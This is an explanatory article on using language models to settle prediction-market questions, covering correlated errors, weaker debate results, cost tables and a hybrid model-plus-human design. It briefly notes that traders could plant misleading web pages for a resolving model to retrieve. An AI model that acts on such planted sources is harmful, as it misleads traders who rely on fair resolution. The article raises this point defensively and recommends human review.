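The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by just 12 questions. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time, because two of them would rarely be wrong about the same question.

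The three models were often wrong together. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three gave the same wrong answer to 114 questions, while independent mistakes at the same rates would have produced only about seven such cases. Voting among the models could not have corrected those 114 answers.

Several of Kota's examples show the models treating missing evidence as a No. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models concluded that it hadn't. Another was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The models worked out that the cuts would total about $825 billion, then answered No because none of the sources showed the bill had become law.

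Sharing sources probably made the models' mistakes more similar. If each had run its own search, one might have found the index's actual value. The test was designed to compare the models' reasoning, so it can't show how much separate searches would help.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The weighted vote agreed with Kalshi on 92.9% of sports questions and 79.4% of political ones, but on only 58% of the 50 questions about companies. Kota cites a similar pattern in a Chainlink Labs test on heavily traded Polymarket markets, where a single model was right on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of political ones.

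All the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But better reasoning can't make up for a source the search didn't find, or settle which of two reasonable readings a platform will choose.

### Why did the debate do worse?

In the debate, the models first answered separately. Each then received the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning, and could revise its own answer.

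Kota attributes the poor result to a model with a confident but wrong argument leading others to abandon correct answers. This is plausible, because people and models can't check a reading of ambiguous news step by step, as they can an arithmetic proof. It also fits the results for OpenAI's model, which dropped 26 correct answers during the debate and corrected only 16 wrong ones. Its mistakes overlapped least with those of the other two models, so it had the most to add to a vote, but the debate pushed its answers towards theirs.

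But persuasion can't explain the whole gap. The debate's final result was wrong on 81 more questions than the simple majority was. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if every harmful change had reversed a result and no helpful change had, persuasion would account for only 45 of the 81 questions.

Most of the extra errors seem to have arisen before the models read one another's arguments. In the debate experiment, all three models agreed from the start on 1,002 questions, and 198 of those answers were wrong. In the experiment without a debate, they agreed on 978 questions, and 114 of those answers were wrong. The two experiments used different prompts, which may be the cause. A fair test would take one set of first answers and compare the vote before and after the debate.

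The thesis gives little reason to add a debate, which uses more resources and changed few answers, but it doesn't show that debate is harmful in general.

### What agreement can hide

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. When Kota's three models agreed, they matched Kalshi 88.3% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority matched it only 57.8% of the time, slightly worse than answering No to every question in the set.

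FutureSearch used the same idea. Its three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and a Claude agent decided those cases. When two of the three Gemini agents agreed, the Claude agent sided with them 74% of the time.

The Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. Claude annulled a few questions, but it could not annul any of the 1,368 on which the Gemini agents agreed, even if the question was flawed.

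A better design would check for annulment separately, before any model answers Yes or No. One agent could open the source named in the criteria and check whether it contains the required figure for the required date. If it doesn't, the question would go to a person, even if every model would answer with high confidence.

### The options compared

Accuracy is the hardest column to fill in. The staff and expert costs assume $100 an hour, 13 minutes for a staff decision, and 55 minutes for each of three experts.

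| Resolver | Evidence on accuracy | Time | Cost per case | Main conflict of interest | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | No measured error rate | Varies | About $22 | They may have approved the question | To the same staff |
| Panel of named experts | No measured error rate | Probably days | About $275 | Small if they can't trade | If the platform offers one |
| Kalshi | No measured error rate | One to more than 12 hours | Staff time | It judges its own contracts | No independent appeal, except in court |
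| UMA's token vote | No measured error rate | Four to six days | Two $750 bonds, one of which is returned with a reward | Voters can hold shares | No further vote |
| Language models | 71% to 90% agreement with official resolutions; four errors in 100 in the FutureSearch audit | Minutes | About a cent | The operator picks the model and prompt | People can review the answer |

The cost for language models is based on UMA's own resolution bot, which Kota says costs about half a cent per question. The bot can answer "too early" when there is little evidence, an option that the models in Kota's experiment didn't have. It also compares its answers with live Polymarket prices, which catches some blunders but makes the bot less independent of the traders whose dispute it is supposed to help settle.

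A model owns no shares, which is an advantage over a token voter. But traders can run the same model themselves and bet on its answer before the official ruling. They could also publish misleading web pages for the model to retrieve. An operator should therefore keep copies of the sources the model used, so that a person can check them later.

### Splitting the work

Models are cheap to run, but people are probably better at hard cases, so a platform can use both. Kota proposes having three models answer each question without seeing one another's answers. If all three agree and their average confidence is high, their answer stands; otherwise, people decide the question.

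Kota set the threshold for high confidence at 0.91, the median for the whole set. The models agreed with high confidence on 563 of the 1,189 questions, or 47%, and matched Kalshi on 97.87% of those. They agreed with lower confidence on another 415 questions, but matched Kalshi on only 75.42% of those.

The next table scales these results to 1,000 questions, assuming that people take 13 minutes per question and get 1% wrong, and that Kalshi's resolutions are always right.

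| What the models settle | Left for people | Hours of work | Models' errors | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 217 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Questions where they agree with high confidence | 526 | 114 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All questions where they agree | 177 | 38 | 96 | 2 | 98 |
| Everything, by majority | 0 | 0 | 171 | 0 | 171 |

Letting the models resolve the questions they agree on with high confidence saves 103 hours and adds about five errors. At $100 an hour, that saves roughly $2,000 per extra error. Letting them resolve every question they agree on, whatever their confidence, saves another 76 hours but adds more than 80 further errors, which is a saving of less than $100 per extra error.

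Whether $2,000 is a good price depends on the size of the market. About half of the Polymarket markets that Mahrous studied were so small that an error would often cost traders less than $2,000. In a market worth millions, a person should check the answer no matter how confident the models are.

If people get 5% of the hard questions wrong instead of 1%, the total in the second row rises from 15 to 36. But the models still add only about five errors, because people would have to decide the hard questions either way.

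Other assumptions matter more:

- The error rate for the confident answers is based on 12 mistakes. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 6 to 17 per 1,000 questions, and the range should really be wider because many of the 1,189 questions come in related pairs.
- Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions that measured its accuracy. A platform should expect somewhat worse results on new ones.
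- Every question in the set had a Yes or No answer. If 3% of the questions that the models settle should instead be annulled, as in the FutureSearch audit, that adds about 14 errors.
- The mix of questions may be different elsewhere. A site with mostly sports results would send fewer questions to people, and one with mostly company news would send more.
- Some of the models' 10 errors may really be Kalshi's. Kalshi and the models could also have made the same mistakes, which this test would count as correct answers.

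A platform can check several of these assumptions as it goes. Having people re-resolve a random 50 of the 474 questions that the models settle takes about 11 hours and would probably reveal a serious problem, such as an error rate of 10%. One batch would not reliably distinguish 2% from 4%, but combining results from several batches would give a more precise estimate.

Traders can help too, at least in the larger markets. The platform could give them a day to challenge each automatic answer and send any challenged question to a person.

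Staff could settle most of the 526 questions left for people by finding the right source. The expert panel would need to take only those where staff disagree about the wording or a trader challenges their decision. Staff and experts should reach their own answer before seeing the models' answers. When Kota's models disagreed, the majority answer was right little more than half the time, even when their average confidence was high, so showing it to a person first could do more harm than good.
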